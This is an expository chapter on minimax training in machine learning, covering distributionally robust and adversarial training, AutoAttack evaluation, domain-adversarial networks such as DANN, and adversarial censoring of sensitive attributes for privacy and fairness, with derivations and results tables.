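The inner problem now separates again into one maximisation per example, and a large penalty weight γ makes each one easy. Suppose the input is the number x = 1 and the loss is x′². With γ = 2, the inner player maximises x′² − 2(x′ − 1)², which has a single peak at x′ = 2. With γ = 0.5, the loss curves upward faster than the penalty, so the expression has no maximum. In general, if the slope of the loss changes smoothly and γ is large enough, the inner problem is strongly concave. It then has a unique best response, gradient ascent finds it quickly, and Danskin's theorem gives the correct gradient for the outer player.

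This yields guarantees that the usual loop lacks. Sinha and colleagues proved that training approaches a stationary point, where the gradient of the worst-case objective is zero, about as fast as ordinary training does. If the inner maximisation is only approximate, its error leaves a fixed inaccuracy that more outer steps do not remove. They also derived a certificate that bounds the worst average loss within distance ρ of the true distribution, for any ρ. With high probability, this loss is at most γρ plus the average penalised maximum on the training data, plus an allowance for the limited sample.

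The guarantees apply only to weak attacks, because they require a large penalty on changes to the input, which keeps those changes small. They also require smooth activation functions instead of the common rectified linear units. The term that accounts for sampling error may also be too large for the guarantees to be useful in practice for a big network. On MNIST, the inner problem was strongly concave for 98 per cent of the training images, and the method resisted small perturbations better than PGD training did. It did worse than other methods when the attacker had a large budget, a case the guarantees do not cover.

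### Robust overfitting

Most deep networks do no worse on test data when trained for longer, but Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) showed in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that longer robust training can reduce robust accuracy on test data. They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues, reducing the outer player's step size after 100 passes through the data. Robust accuracy on the test images jumped to 56.8 per cent shortly afterwards, then declined to 48.6 per cent by the end of training, while the robust loss on the training images kept falling. They named this robust overfitting. It is a separate problem from catastrophic overfitting, a failure of training with one-step attacks.

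They found the same pattern on other datasets. Final robust accuracy was below its peak by 6.6 percentage points on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, by 6.7 points on CIFAR-100 and by 22.8 points on ImageNet. Larger networks, smoother reductions of the step size and standard forms of regularisation did not prevent the drop. The simplest remedy was early stopping, which means using the version of the network that did best during training on held-out images under attack. Goodfellow and colleagues had already used this rule in 2014, after noticing that error on clean validation images had levelled off while error on attacked ones had not.

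Early stopping also accounted for most of the apparent gain from the newer TRADES objective. Zhang and colleagues had reported 56.6 per cent robust accuracy for a TRADES network taken from an early point in training. When Rice and colleagues let TRADES run to the end, its robust accuracy dropped to 49.4 per cent, while plain PGD training with early stopping reached 56.8 per cent. The 56.6 and 56.8 per cent figures are both somewhat inflated, because the test images were used to choose when to stop.

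Robust overfitting limits how much a better solver can help in minimax training generally. The outer minimization kept lowering the worst-case loss on the 50,000 training images, but the improvement stopped carrying over to new images. Of the remedies Rice and colleagues tried, only extra unlabelled data sometimes beat early stopping, although the results varied widely from one point in training to the next.

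### How AutoAttack measures robust accuracy

Any attack gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy, because a classifier that labels an image correctly under one attack may mislabel it under a better one. A weak attack therefore overstates how robust a defence is. Most researchers now use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to tune. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction, and one is a random search that needs no gradients. AutoAttack runs them in sequence, and an image counts towards robust accuracy only if the classifier labels it correctly after every attack. The public leaderboard RobustBench ranks defences by this number.

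Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, point out that AutoAttack does not show how far its result is from the true worst case. Under the same kind of per-pixel budget, their own combinations of attacks did at least as well as AutoAttack on 10 of 13 defences. They also point out that the ranking depends on ε, because one network may be ahead at a small budget and another at a larger one. When they changed ε from the leaderboard's standard value, all 10 ImageNet defences they ranked under a per-pixel budget moved by at least two places.

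If a classifier uses random numbers to make predictions, its gradient changes from one run to the next, so a randomised version of AutoAttack averages the gradient over many runs. Its scores are not directly comparable with those from the standard version.

### Generated data and the current records

Robust overfitting may come from having too few training images, and a generative model can supply more. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained their best CIFAR-10 network on 300 million different synthetic images, 6,000 times the size of the original training set. They used the TRADES objective with β = 5 and 10 steps of PGD, so each outer step took about nine times as much computation as an ordinary training step. The network reached 74 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack with ε = 8/255, up from the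 previous best of 71 per cent.

To see how far this could go, they trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of synthetic data and fitted a formula to the results:

loss = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and A, a and b are constants. B and E depend on the quality of the synthetic images. As N and D grow, the first two terms approach zero, leaving E. The fit showed that earlier work had split computation poorly between network size and data. A better split matched the previous best result with 20 per cent less training computation. But the fit predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90 per cent, even with unlimited images of perfect quality. Reaching that level would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors then available.

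Bartoldson and colleagues then showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best network. From this small study they estimated that human accuracy on attacked images is also about 90 per cent, because roughly a tenth of the images no longer look like their original label. One altered horse, for example, did not look like a horse to them. The robust objective keeps the label yᵢ fixed, which assumes that no change within ε alters what a picture shows. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, that assumption fails often enough that 100 per cent accuracy on attacked images is the wrong target.

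The best results have risen slowly since. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed RobustBench in July 2026. The most robust of the 98 CIFAR-10 networks listed at a perturbation budget of 8/255 had 75.28 per cent robust accuracy and 93.6 per cent clean accuracy. The newest entries dated from 2024. The 98 networks averaged 53.4 per cent robust accuracy. Average robust accuracy was lower on harder datasets, at 32.1 per cent on CIFAR-100 with the same budget and 46.7 per cent on ImageNet with a budget of 4/255.

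In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) have since reported a higher score for a network built without adversarial training. They replaced the usual units with coupled oscillators, whose states pull on one another so that a disturbance in a few of them tends to die out. They trained the network first to predict one altered view of an image from another, then to classify images. It reached 76.6 per cent on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, or 65.0 per cent without the first stage. Because the oscillators start from random states, the score comes from the randomised version of AutoAttack, and it does not show that the network beats the leaderboard's 75.28 per cent. Its clean accuracy is also lower than that of the large adversarially trained networks. The result does suggest that a network can become robust to worst-case perturbations without being trained on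 them.

### Perturbing embeddings and activations

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed list. The inner player cannot nudge a token by 0.01, so PGD does not apply to the text itself. It can apply one stage later, because the model first turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers, and each of its layers then produces further lists, called activations. With E(x) for the embeddings of a text x and y for the output that the model should give, the robust objective becomes

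min over u of (1/n) Σᵢ [ max over δᵢ of ℓ(u; E(xᵢ) + δᵢ, yᵢ) ]

and the training loop is otherwise the same. The inner player no longer matches a real attacker as closely as it does for images. Most altered embeddings correspond to no text that anyone could type, so the model trains against some attacks that it will never meet. A reworded request, on the other hand, may have embeddings far outside the budget, and a low worst-case loss guarantees nothing about it.

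When the perturbation is applied to a hidden layer instead of the input, the outer player can weaken its effect by scaling up the activations. When Goodfellow and colleagues perturbed the hidden layers of image classifiers, networks with unbounded activations learned activations so large that a change of size ε hardly mattered. Networks with bounded activations could not do this, and for them perturbing the hidden layers worked about as well as perturbing the input. Rotating the activations also prevented the problem, since a rotation by a given angle has the same relative effect at any scale, but it improved accuracy on clean images much less than perturbing the input did. Embeddings have the same problem if training can change them, because doubling every embedding halves the effective budget.

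## Domain adaptation: hiding which domain an input came from

A bank that trains a classifier on labelled scans cannot directly measure its error on unlabelled photographs. Shai Ben-David and colleagues, in papers of 2006 and 2010, proved an upper limit on that error. If a classifier c gets a share R_S(c) of source inputs wrong and a share R_T(c) of target inputs wrong, then

R_T(c) ≤ R_S(c) + d + β

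The source error R_S(c) is measured on labelled data. The divergence d measures how differently the two domains are distributed, as the largest difference between how often two classifiers from a chosen family disagree on source inputs and how often they disagree on target inputs. The last term, β, is the smallest total R_S(c₀) + R_T(c₀) that a single classifier c₀ in the family can reach.

Suppose c is wrong on 3 per cent of source inputs, and c₀ on 2 per cent of source inputs and 4 per cent of target inputs, so β is 0.06. Wherever c and c₀ disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so they disagree on at most 5 per cent of the source. If d is 0.10, they disagree on at most 15 per cent of the target. On the rest of the target, c is wrong only where c₀ is also wrong, which adds at most 4 per cent. The target error of c is therefore at most 19 per cent, which is 0.03 + 0.10 + 0.06.

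In *Domain Adversarial Training A Game Perspective*, Acuna, Law and colleagues (2022) give a compact bound of this kind and note that methods usually treat β as negligible, because nobody can estimate it without target labels. If the same image needs different labels in the two domains, β is large and the bound guarantees little.

### How a discriminator estimates the divergence

The inputs on which two classifiers disagree form a region. If a discriminator can mark out every such region, d is at most the largest difference it can find between the fraction of one domain's inputs that fall inside a region and the fraction of the other's. Finding that difference requires knowing which dataset each input came from, but no task labels.

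Suppose the discriminator answers "target" for a share a of source inputs and a share b of target inputs. With equal numbers from each domain, its error rate is

error = ½ (a + 1 − b)

so b − a = 1 − 2 × error. An error rate of 50 per cent gives a difference of 0, and a perfect discriminator gives 1. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, report twice this number, which they call the proxy A-distance. They train a discriminator on half of the data and measure its error on the other half. A poorly trained discriminator makes more errors than necessary and so underestimates the divergence.

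The same bound holds for features z in place of inputs x, so the encoder can lower d by computing features that look alike in both domains. But it can also change β by discarding information that the target task needs.

The bound is only an upper limit, so a lower divergence does not guarantee a lower error. In Ganin and colleagues' tests on 12 transfers between Amazon reviews of different products, such as from books to kitchen appliances, better features helped more than hiding the domain. A small network without adaptation averaged 76.1 per cent accuracy on the target, and adding a discriminator raised this to only 76.3 per cent. Features from a denoising autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct text from a corrupted copy, raised the average to 80.3 per cent without a discriminator, although they made the domains easier to tell apart than the raw data did. Training with a discriminator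 on top of those features reduced the divergence and raised accuracy to 81.3 per cent.

### A training step

Ganin and colleagues call their method a domain-adversarial neural network, or DANN. In their image experiments, each step uses 128 images, half from each domain. The program

1. runs the encoder on all 128 images to get their features;
2. runs the task head on the source features and computes the task loss T;
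3. runs the discriminator on all the features and computes its loss A, the sum of its average losses on the two domains;
4. updates all three networks.

With μ for the step size and ∇ for a gradient in the parameters shown, the updates are

e′ = e − μ (∇ₑT − λ ∇ₑA)

h′ = h − μ ∇ₕT

v′ = v − μ ∇ᵥA

The task head and discriminator each reduce their own loss, while the encoder reduces the task loss and raises the discriminator's. All three use gradients from the same pass, so training is simultaneous gradient descent-ascent, though Acuna and colleagues analyse it as a three-player game instead of a two-player one.

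Standard software computes gradients by backpropagation, which works backwards from a loss through each layer. If the program simply connected the discriminator to the encoder, backpropagation would add the two losses' gradients and train the encoder to help the discriminator. A gradient reversal layer between them corrects the sign:

forward: R(z) = z

backward: dR/dz = −λI

Here I is the identity matrix. The layer passes the features through unchanged and multiplies the gradient by −λ on the way back. No mathematical function does both, since the derivative of R(z) = z is +I, but a program can use one rule for the forward pass and another for the backward pass. An ordinary optimiser can then train the whole model without special handling for the maximisation. Ganin and colleagues define the layer with −1 and put λ in the loss, which has the same effect on the encoder.

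Suppose z is a single number, and raising it slightly increases the task loss at a rate of 0.2 and the discriminator's loss at a rate of 0.5. With λ = 1, the combined slope for the encoder is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, so the encoder raises z, which worsens the task loss but also increases the discriminator's loss. With λ = 0.1, the slope is 0.15 and the encoder lowers z instead.

At the start of training, the discriminator's gradient is mostly noise. Ganin and colleagues therefore increase λ gradually:

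λ = 2 / (1 + exp(−10p)) − 1

Here p is the fraction of training completed. λ starts at 0, reaches 0.46 after a tenth of training and 0.76 after a fifth, and is close to 1 from the halfway point. The schedule affects only the encoder. The discriminator keeps a weight of 1 throughout, so that it learns as fast as the task head.

### Results on digits and objects

The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, that Ganin and colleagues measured on the target domain. MNIST-M consists of MNIST digits blended into patches of colour photographs, and GTSRB is a set of photographed German traffic signs. The last column gives the share of the accuracy gap between training on source labels and training on target labels that DANN closed.

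| Source → target | Source labels only | DANN | Target labels | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST → MNIST-M | 52.3 | 76.7 | 96.0 | 56 |
| Synthetic numbers → SVHN | 86.7 | 91.1 | 92.2 | 80 |
| SVHN → MNIST | 54.9 | 73.9 | 99.4 | 43 |
| Synthetic signs → GTSRB | 79.0 | 88.7 | 99.8 | 46 |

The reverse of the third transfer, from MNIST to SVHN, failed. A network trained on MNIST got about 25 per cent of SVHN house numbers right, and DANN did not improve on that. The features learned from MNIST's plain white-on-black digits kept the two domains far apart, whereas those learned from the more varied SVHN images already overlapped across the domains.

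To test object recognition, Ganin and colleagues used Office-31, which has 31 categories of office items in images from Amazon's website, a digital SLR camera and a webcam. They started from an AlexNet network already trained on ImageNet. DANN raised accuracy from 64.2 to 73.0 per cent on the transfer from Amazon to webcam images. Accuracy on transfers between the two cameras was already high, and DANN raised it from 96.1 to 96.4 per cent in one direction and from 97.8 to 99.2 per cent in the other.

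λ is also hard to choose without target labels. For the review experiments, Ganin and colleagues used reverse validation. They trained a classifier, used it to label the target data, then trained a second classifier in the opposite direction, from the target data with those guessed labels back to the source. They tested the second classifier against the true source labels, and a setting that gives it high accuracy is probably a good one.

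### What a perfect discriminator computes

Hold the encoder fixed, and let p_S(z) and p_T(z) be the probabilities of the feature value z in the two domains. If D(z) is the discriminator's probability that z came from the source, its best response maximises

V = Σ p_S(z) log D(z) + Σ p_T(z) log(1 − D(z))

which is −A. The discriminator can choose D(z) separately for each z, so it is enough to maximise one pair of terms. Their slope in D(z) is p_S(z)/D(z) − p_T(z)/(1 − D(z)), which is zero at

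D*(z) = p_S(z) / (p_S(z) + p_T(z))

Both terms are concave, so this is the maximum. To find its value, let m(z) be the average of p_S(z) and p_T(z). Then D*(z) = p_S(z)/(2m(z)), and substituting it into V gives

V* = Σ p_S log(p_S/m) + Σ p_T log(p_T/m) − 2 log 2

Each of the two sums is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of one domain from the average. Half their total is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, JSD, so

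V* = 2 JSD − log 4

The encoder and task head therefore minimise T + 2λ JSD, plus a constant, when the discriminator is optimal. JSD is 0 when the two feature distributions are identical and log 2, or about 0.693, when they do not overlap at all. Goodfellow and colleagues derived the same result for generative adversarial networks.

Take a feature with two possible values, which occur with probabilities (0.8, 0.2) in the source and (0.4, 0.6) in the target. The perfect discriminator outputs 0.8/1.2 = 0.667 for the first value and 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for the second. This gives

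V* = 0.8 log 0.667 + 0.2 log 0.25 + 0.4 log 0.333 + 0.6 log 0.75 = −1.214

Adding log 4 = 1.386 to V and halving the result gives a JSD of about 0.086 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. A discriminator that always outputs 0.5 would reach only V = −1.386, which would give an estimated JSD of zero, as if the domains were identical.

A JSD of 0 still does not guarantee correct labels. If the encoder places target 3s where the source 8s lie and target 8s where the source 3s lie, the overall distributions can match while the task head mislabels all of those digits. Matching can also force errors when the domains contain different proportions of each label.

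### Other inner players

Several variants of DANN change the inner player's input or what it measures. *EmoPhone* (2026) summarises the conditional domain adversarial network (CDAN) as giving the discriminator the task head's predictions as well as the features. The usual implementation multiplies every feature by every predicted class probability, so 256 features and 31 classes produce 7,936 inputs. These products make it easier for a discriminator with limited capacity and time to find a mismatch within one class, although a perfect discriminator would gain nothing from them, because the predictions are themselves computed from z. CDAN cannot detect the exchange of 3s and 8s, since the task head's predictions are wrong in the same way.

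Margin disparity replaces the discriminator with a second task classifier. This classifier, the inner player, is trained to agree with the task head on source inputs and disagree with it on target inputs, while the encoder is trained to prevent such disagreement. The method follows the Ben-David bound more closely than DANN does, because the bound's divergence term d is defined by disagreements between classifiers. It is called "margin" disparity because it measures disagreement by how far one label's score leads the others, rather than only by whether the predicted labels differ. A related method, maximum classifier discrepancy (MCD), trains two task classifiers on the source labels and maximizes their disagreement on target inputs.

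A Wasserstein critic gives each z a score instead of a probability. It maximises the average source score minus the average target score, with its slope limited to at most 1. The maximum is the Wasserstein-1 distance, the smallest average distance that features must move to turn the source distribution into the target distribution. If all source features lie at 0 and all target features at some other point t, JSD is log 2 however far away t is, so it gives the encoder no direction in which to move the features. The Wasserstein distance is |t|, which shrinks as the features approach each other. *Simulations of Common Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Algorithms for Image Classification* (Chaddad, Wu and colleagues, 2025) includes this critic in its survey, along with methods that use several discriminators to align the domains in finer detail.

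JSD also belongs to a larger family, the f-divergences, which have the form

Σ p_T(z) ψ(p_S(z)/p_T(z))

for a convex function ψ with ψ(1) = 0. To estimate one, the inner player chooses a function g(z) that maximises the source average of g(z) minus the target average of ψ*(g(z)), where ψ*(t) is the maximum over r of rt − ψ(r). DANN's objective is the case g = log D with ψ*(t) = −log(1 − exp t). Other choices weight the same mismatch differently. In the two-valued example, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the source from the target is 0.335, and the total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences, is 0.4. The first grows without limit when a source feature becomes very rare in the target, but the second never exceeds 1. Acuna and colleagues use this family to put DANN, MCD and margin disparity in one formula, in which the choice of ψ and of the inner player's loss defines each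 method.

### Comparisons with newer methods

DANN and CDAN remain standard baselines but are no longer among the most accurate methods. Chaddad and colleagues reran common methods on Office-31 and on Office-Home, a harder set of everyday objects in four visual styles. Average accuracy, in per cent, was as follows.

| Method | How it uses the target images | Office-31 | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|---|
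| DANN | Discriminator | 85.0 | 63.1 |
| DSAN | Formula that matches the domains class by class | 86.3 | 65.6 |
| BNM | Reward for confident and varied predictions | 87.1 | 66.6 |
| SSRT | Training on the network's own predictions | 91.6 | 72.4 |

SSRT uses a transformer, a newer type of network than the ResNet-50 used in the other rows, so its adaptation method does not explain its whole lead. Settings also matter about as much as the choice of method. On Office-Home, DANN's published score of 57.6 per cent was 5.5 points below the rerun, while SSRT's published score of 85.4 per cent was 13 points above a rerun with small batches.

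Another comparison, *On the Transferability and Discriminability of Repersentation Learning in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025), ranks methods by average accuracy over 12 object categories. DANN came 25th, one place above a network with no adaptation, and CDAN came 20th.

Small target datasets widen the gap. In *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026) gave each method 100 unlabelled target images per class for the transfer from SVHN to MNIST. A network with no adaptation reached 59.6 per cent accuracy, CDAN 63.4 and DANN 66.0. MCD did much better, at 79.1 per cent, so the weakness lies more in the domain discriminator than in adversarial training. ATDOC, which trains on guessed target labels, reached 83.3 per cent. Kim and colleagues' own method did best, at 94.4 per cent. It is also a minimax game, in which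 the inner player perturbs the target features and reweights several estimates of their labels. They tuned all the methods on ten labelled target images per class, which a user with no target labels could not do.

On Waterbirds, where birds appear against land or water, DANN reduced accuracy to 35.8 per cent, from 48.4 per cent without adaptation. Kim and colleagues attribute this to DANN aligning the backgrounds instead of the birds. The target domain also contained only one combination of bird and background, and so only one label, which is an extreme case of label proportions differing between domains.

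### Adaptation after large-scale pretraining

Most current systems begin with a backbone, an encoder pretrained on a large general dataset, which often leaves less room for adversarial training to improve accuracy. Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Contrastive-Adversarial Representation Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, trained networks from scratch on Office-31. On the transfer from SLR to webcam images, DANN raised accuracy from 28.9 to 63.4 per cent. Ganin and colleagues had gained only 0.3 points on the same transfer with a pretrained network, because it was already 96.1 per cent accurate. But adversarial training cannot supply features that the network lacks. On Office-Home, none of Jiao and colleagues' networks trained from scratch exceeded 17 per cent accuracy on any of six transfers, and DANN did no better overall than training on the source alone.

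*UDA-Bench* (Kalluri, Ravichandran and Chandraker, 2024) compared adaptation methods under the same conditions and found that their benefits shrink as backbones improve. *PAS* (2026) cites a stronger result from 2022, in which the best pretraining, without any target data, beat the best adaptation methods.

Language models show when an adversary can still help. Tran, Lahni and colleagues (2026), in *Is Domain Adaptation Always Helpful?*, kept pretrained text backbones frozen and trained a small network on top to tell positive from negative reviews. They scored it by macro F1, which averages a measure of accuracy over the classes and runs from 0 to 1. On film reviews, which resemble the product and restaurant reviews in the source, no adaptation method improved on the baseline by a meaningful amount. On financial news, the results depended on the backbone:

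| Backbone | No adaptation | DANN | Mean matching | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 0.309 | 0.389 | 0.442 | 0.637 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 0.632 | 0.708 | 0.728 | 0.665 |
| FinBERT, pretrained on financial text | 0.902 | 0.796 | 0.923 | 0.891 |

Mean matching, which uses maximum mean discrepancy to compare average features in the two domains, beat DANN on all three backbones. Tran and colleagues suggest that DANN lowered FinBERT's score by erasing distinctions specific to finance, as an encoder should if it is to hide that a text is financial. Their test set had only 93 examples, and they ran most settings once, so small differences in the table are unreliable.

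Target data is still useful after pretraining, however. *Source-Free Domain Adaptation with Vision-Language Prior* (2026) starts from CLIP, a model trained on a very large collection of captioned images, and a classifier trained on the source. Its method combines knowledge from both models while adapting to unlabelled target images, and it beat unadapted CLIP on every task. It uses distillation, in which one model is trained on another's predictions, rather than a domain discriminator.

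## Censoring: hiding a sensitive attribute

Data that people release for one purpose often reveals something else. Hamm studied a public set of smartphone motion recordings. An app might use such recordings only to tell whether the owner is walking, sitting or climbing stairs. A simple classifier recognised the activity with 97 per cent accuracy, but another identified which of 15 people had produced the recording with 70 per cent accuracy, compared with 7 per cent for guessing. Deleting names would not have helped, because the way people move identifies them. Similarly, Edwards and Storkey note that a model can still depend on sex or race after that column is deleted, through any other column that correlates with it.

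The right test of a representation depends on why someone wants to hide s. For privacy, the test is how often an attacker can guess s from z. For fairness, the recipient may already know s, and the test is how much later decisions or errors differ between groups.

*Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) describes the fairness case through a data owner who sells representations to a vendor, who then trains a classifier on them. An indifferent vendor cares only about accuracy and may discriminate by accident, while an adversarial vendor discriminates on purpose. During training, the task head stands in for the indifferent vendor and the censoring adversary for the adversarial one.

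### Hamm's minimax filter

Hamm calls the encoder a filter. A designer trains it on public data and hands it out, and users then filter their own data before sending it anywhere. In each round of training, the program

1. holds the filter fixed and trains the adversary until it is close to its best response;
2. trains the task head on the same filtered data in the same way;
3. computes the filter's gradient with both classifiers held fixed;
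4. searches along the descent direction for a good step size and moves the filter.

This method nearly solves the inner problem before every outer step, unlike gradient descent-ascent. Hamm used logistic regression, a linear classifier, for both the adversary and the task head, with a small penalty on large weights. Each classifier therefore has a single best solution, so Danskin's theorem gives the correct gradient. If the classifiers are neural networks, the method becomes a heuristic. Even with a linear filter and a linear adversary, the privacy term is concave in both the filter's and the adversary's parameters, so the theorems that guarantee a saddle point do not apply.

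The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, that Hamm measured on three datasets before any filtering.

| Data | Task to keep | Attribute to hide | Task accuracy | Attack accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face photographs | Smiling or not | Sex | 90 | 90 | 50 |
| Speech | Happy or not | Speaker, out of 43 | 84 | 62 | 2 |
| Phone motion | Activity, out of 6 | Person, out of 15 | 97 | 70 | 7 |

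With the task weighted ten times as heavily as privacy, the best minimax filter on each dataset reduced the attack's accuracy to near chance with little loss in task performance. Standard compression methods did not achieve this. On speech, attackers could still identify the right speaker 40 to 50 per cent of the time after compression. An older linear filter, which reduces the covariance between the filtered data and the hidden label, did nearly as well as the minimax filters on speech and motion but poorly on faces.

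These attackers were logistic regressions, like the adversary in training, so the results are weak evidence about stronger attackers. The face test also had only 100 images, so an accuracy near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 5 points. For linear filters and classifiers, Hamm proved that a filter trained on N examples comes within 4(1 + ρ)r/√N of the best filter's objective on new data, where ρ is the weight on the task and r is the greatest length of an input. With the 1,740 training faces, ρ = 10 and inputs scaled so that r = 1, this is about 1.05. The log losses of a perfect adversary and a guessing one differ by only 0.69, so the bound is too loose to guarantee the performance of a filter trained on that many images.

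### Edwards and Storkey's alternating steps

Edwards and Storkey took the opposite approach to the inner problem and updated the adversary one gradient step at a time. Their system has an encoder, a decoder that reconstructs x from z, a task head and an adversary. For each batch, the program runs all four networks and sums their weighted losses. It then updates either the adversary or the other three, alternating between batches. Edwards and Storkey also tried pausing the adversary when its accuracy passed 90 per cent and the encoder when the adversary's accuracy fell below 60 per cent, which sometimes helped.

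They tested fairness on two datasets. Adult holds 45,222 records from the US census, and the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year without favouring either sex. Diabetes holds about 100,000 hospital records, and the task is to predict readmission without depending on whether the patient is white. They scored each model by

accuracy − t × disparity

where disparity is the difference between the two groups' rates of positive predictions, and t sets how much it matters. A model with 84 per cent accuracy and a disparity of 0.10 scores 0.74 at t = 1.

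Edwards and Storkey compared the adversarial method with an earlier one that represents each person by degrees of membership in a set of clusters. They tried 100 random settings of each method on each of five splits of the data, and chose the best setting on validation data for each t from 0 to 3. The adversarial method scored higher at every t on both datasets. The difference was statistically significant for most values of t on Adult, and up to about t = 2 on Diabetes. Raising the adversary's weight relative to the task's weight lowered disparity roughly in proportion, until further increases had little effect. These results measure a classifier's decisions, so they do not show how well an attacker could have recovered sex or race from z.

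A third experiment removed text from photographs. Edwards and Storkey printed text at random positions on half of a training set drawn from about 10,000 face pictures. The adversary predicted from each reconstructed picture whether the original had text on it. Although no face appeared both with and without text in training, the encoder and decoder learned to replace the letters with plausible skin and hair, with flaws visible only on zooming in. Removing signs of a person's sex would be harder, because they affect the whole picture rather than one patch, and Edwards and Storkey left that for later work.

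### What a perfect adversary computes

Both methods train the adversary with log loss. Let p(s|z) be the true probability of s given z, and q(s|z) the adversary's estimate. The adversary's average loss is

A = −Σ p(s, z) log q(s|z) = H(s|z) + Σ p(z) KL( p(·|z) ‖ q(·|z) )

The second term is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the true distribution p from the estimate q. It is never negative and is zero when q equals p, so a perfect adversary outputs the true probabilities, and its loss is the conditional entropy H(s|z).

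The mutual information between z and s is the amount by which seeing z reduces the uncertainty about s:

I(z; s) = H(s) − H(s|z)

The encoder cannot change H(s), which depends only on how common each value of s is. Raising a perfect adversary's loss is therefore the same as lowering I(z; s), and the encoder and task head together minimise T + λ I(z; s) plus a constant.

Suppose s is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and z is a single bit that matches s 75 per cent of the time. Then

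H(s) = log 2 = 0.693 nats

H(s|z) = −0.75 log 0.75 − 0.25 log 0.25 = 0.562 nats

I(z; s) = 0.693 − 0.562 = 0.131 nats

An encoder that hid s completely would bring the last figure to 0, and one that revealed it completely would bring it to 0.693.

An imperfect adversary has a higher loss than H(s|z), so the leak appears smaller than it is. For example, an adversary that guesses s correctly three times out of four but gives each guess a probability of only 60 per cent has a loss of 0.612, and the apparent leak is 0.081 nats. If the same adversary is overconfident and gives each guess 95 per cent, its loss is 0.787. This is worse than the 0.693 it would get by ignoring z, so the apparent leak is negative.

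During training, the encoder can lower this underestimate of the leak either by removing information about s or by encoding it in a form the current adversary does not detect. The adversary's loss alone does not distinguish the two cases, so a fresh attacker is needed.

### Matching the adversary's loss to a fairness criterion

Mutual information is a reasonable target for privacy, but Madras and colleagues argue that log loss is poorly suited to fairness when groups differ in size. The two-valued feature from the domain adaptation example takes its first value with probability 0.8 in the first group and 0.4 in the second. If the groups are the same size, the feature carries 0.086 nats of information about group membership. If 90 per cent of people belong to the first group, it carries only 0.033 nats, and the best guess is the first group whatever the feature's value. In both cases, a lender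 who approves everyone with the first value approves 80 per cent of the first group and 40 per cent of the second.

Madras and colleagues therefore gave the adversary a score in which each group counts equally, however small it is. If h(z) is the adversary's guess at s, between 0 and 1, the adversary maximises

(average of h(z) where s = 1) − (average of h(z) where s = 0)

In the lending example, the adversary's best score is 0.4 whatever the group sizes. Edwards and Storkey proved that a lender's disparity cannot exceed the adversary's best score, because the adversary could copy any lender's decisions or reverse them. They trained on log loss, which is only a proxy for that limit.

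The score above corresponds to demographic parity, which requires equal rates of positive predictions in the two groups. Another criterion, equalised odds, requires equal rates of false positives and of false negatives. Its adversary also receives the true label y, and its score adds up the differences for each value of y. Equal opportunity requires only one of the two error rates to match, and Madras and colleagues used the false positive rate. The criteria based on errors suit fairness better than privacy. For example, if an illness is more common among old people, a representation that satisfies equalised odds may reveal the illness, and through it something about age.

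To test a representation, Madras and colleagues froze the encoder and trained an ordinary classifier on new data, with nothing to make it fair. *Learning Controllable Fair Representations* (2018) gives the remaining gaps for their method on Adult:

| Criterion used in training | Demographic parity gap | Equalised odds gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 0.029 | 0.244 | 0.027 |
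| Equalised odds | 0.125 | 0.074 | 0.037 |
| Equal opportunity | 0.098 | 0.154 | 0.022 |

Each version did best on the criterion it was trained for. The parity version brought the two sexes' rates of positive predictions within 3 percentage points of each other, but its equalised odds gap was more than three times that of the equalised odds version. A designer therefore has to choose a definition of fairness before training.

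Madras and colleagues also tested whether fairness carries over to tasks the encoder was not trained for. They used insurance records of more than 60,000 patients, with s showing whether a patient was over 70. After training the encoder, they trained ten new classifiers on z, each predicting claims for a different medical condition. On average, the equalised odds gap was about 20 per cent smaller than for classifiers trained on the raw data, and their method was the fairest of the five compared on seven of the ten conditions. An adversary that saw only the original task head's output and the true label helped much less, because it could not detect information in z that the original task did not use.

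The censored representation made decisions fairer but did not hide age. A newly trained attacker identified the age group from it with 76.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 78.7 per cent from an uncensored representation and about 74 per cent from always giving the same answer.

### How the promise differs from differential privacy

Differential privacy is the best-known formal definition of privacy, and it protects against something else. A randomised procedure M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set of outputs O,

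P(M(D) is in O) ≤ exp(κ) × P(M(D′) is in O)

Here κ is the privacy parameter, which most papers write as ε. With κ = 0.1, one person's record can make an output at most about 10.5 per cent more likely. Adding random noise is the usual way to achieve this, and a smaller κ requires more noise.

Differential privacy's guarantee covers every person and every attacker, whatever the attacker already knows, and the designer doesn't have to name a sensitive attribute. But it limits only what the output reveals because someone's record was included. A differentially private study could still show that gait predicts sex, and an attacker could apply that pattern to people who never took part. Censoring is meant to block this kind of inference, but only for the attributes the designer chose. Feutry and colleagues, who censor identity, state that they do not assign a privacy level to a dataset or a method.

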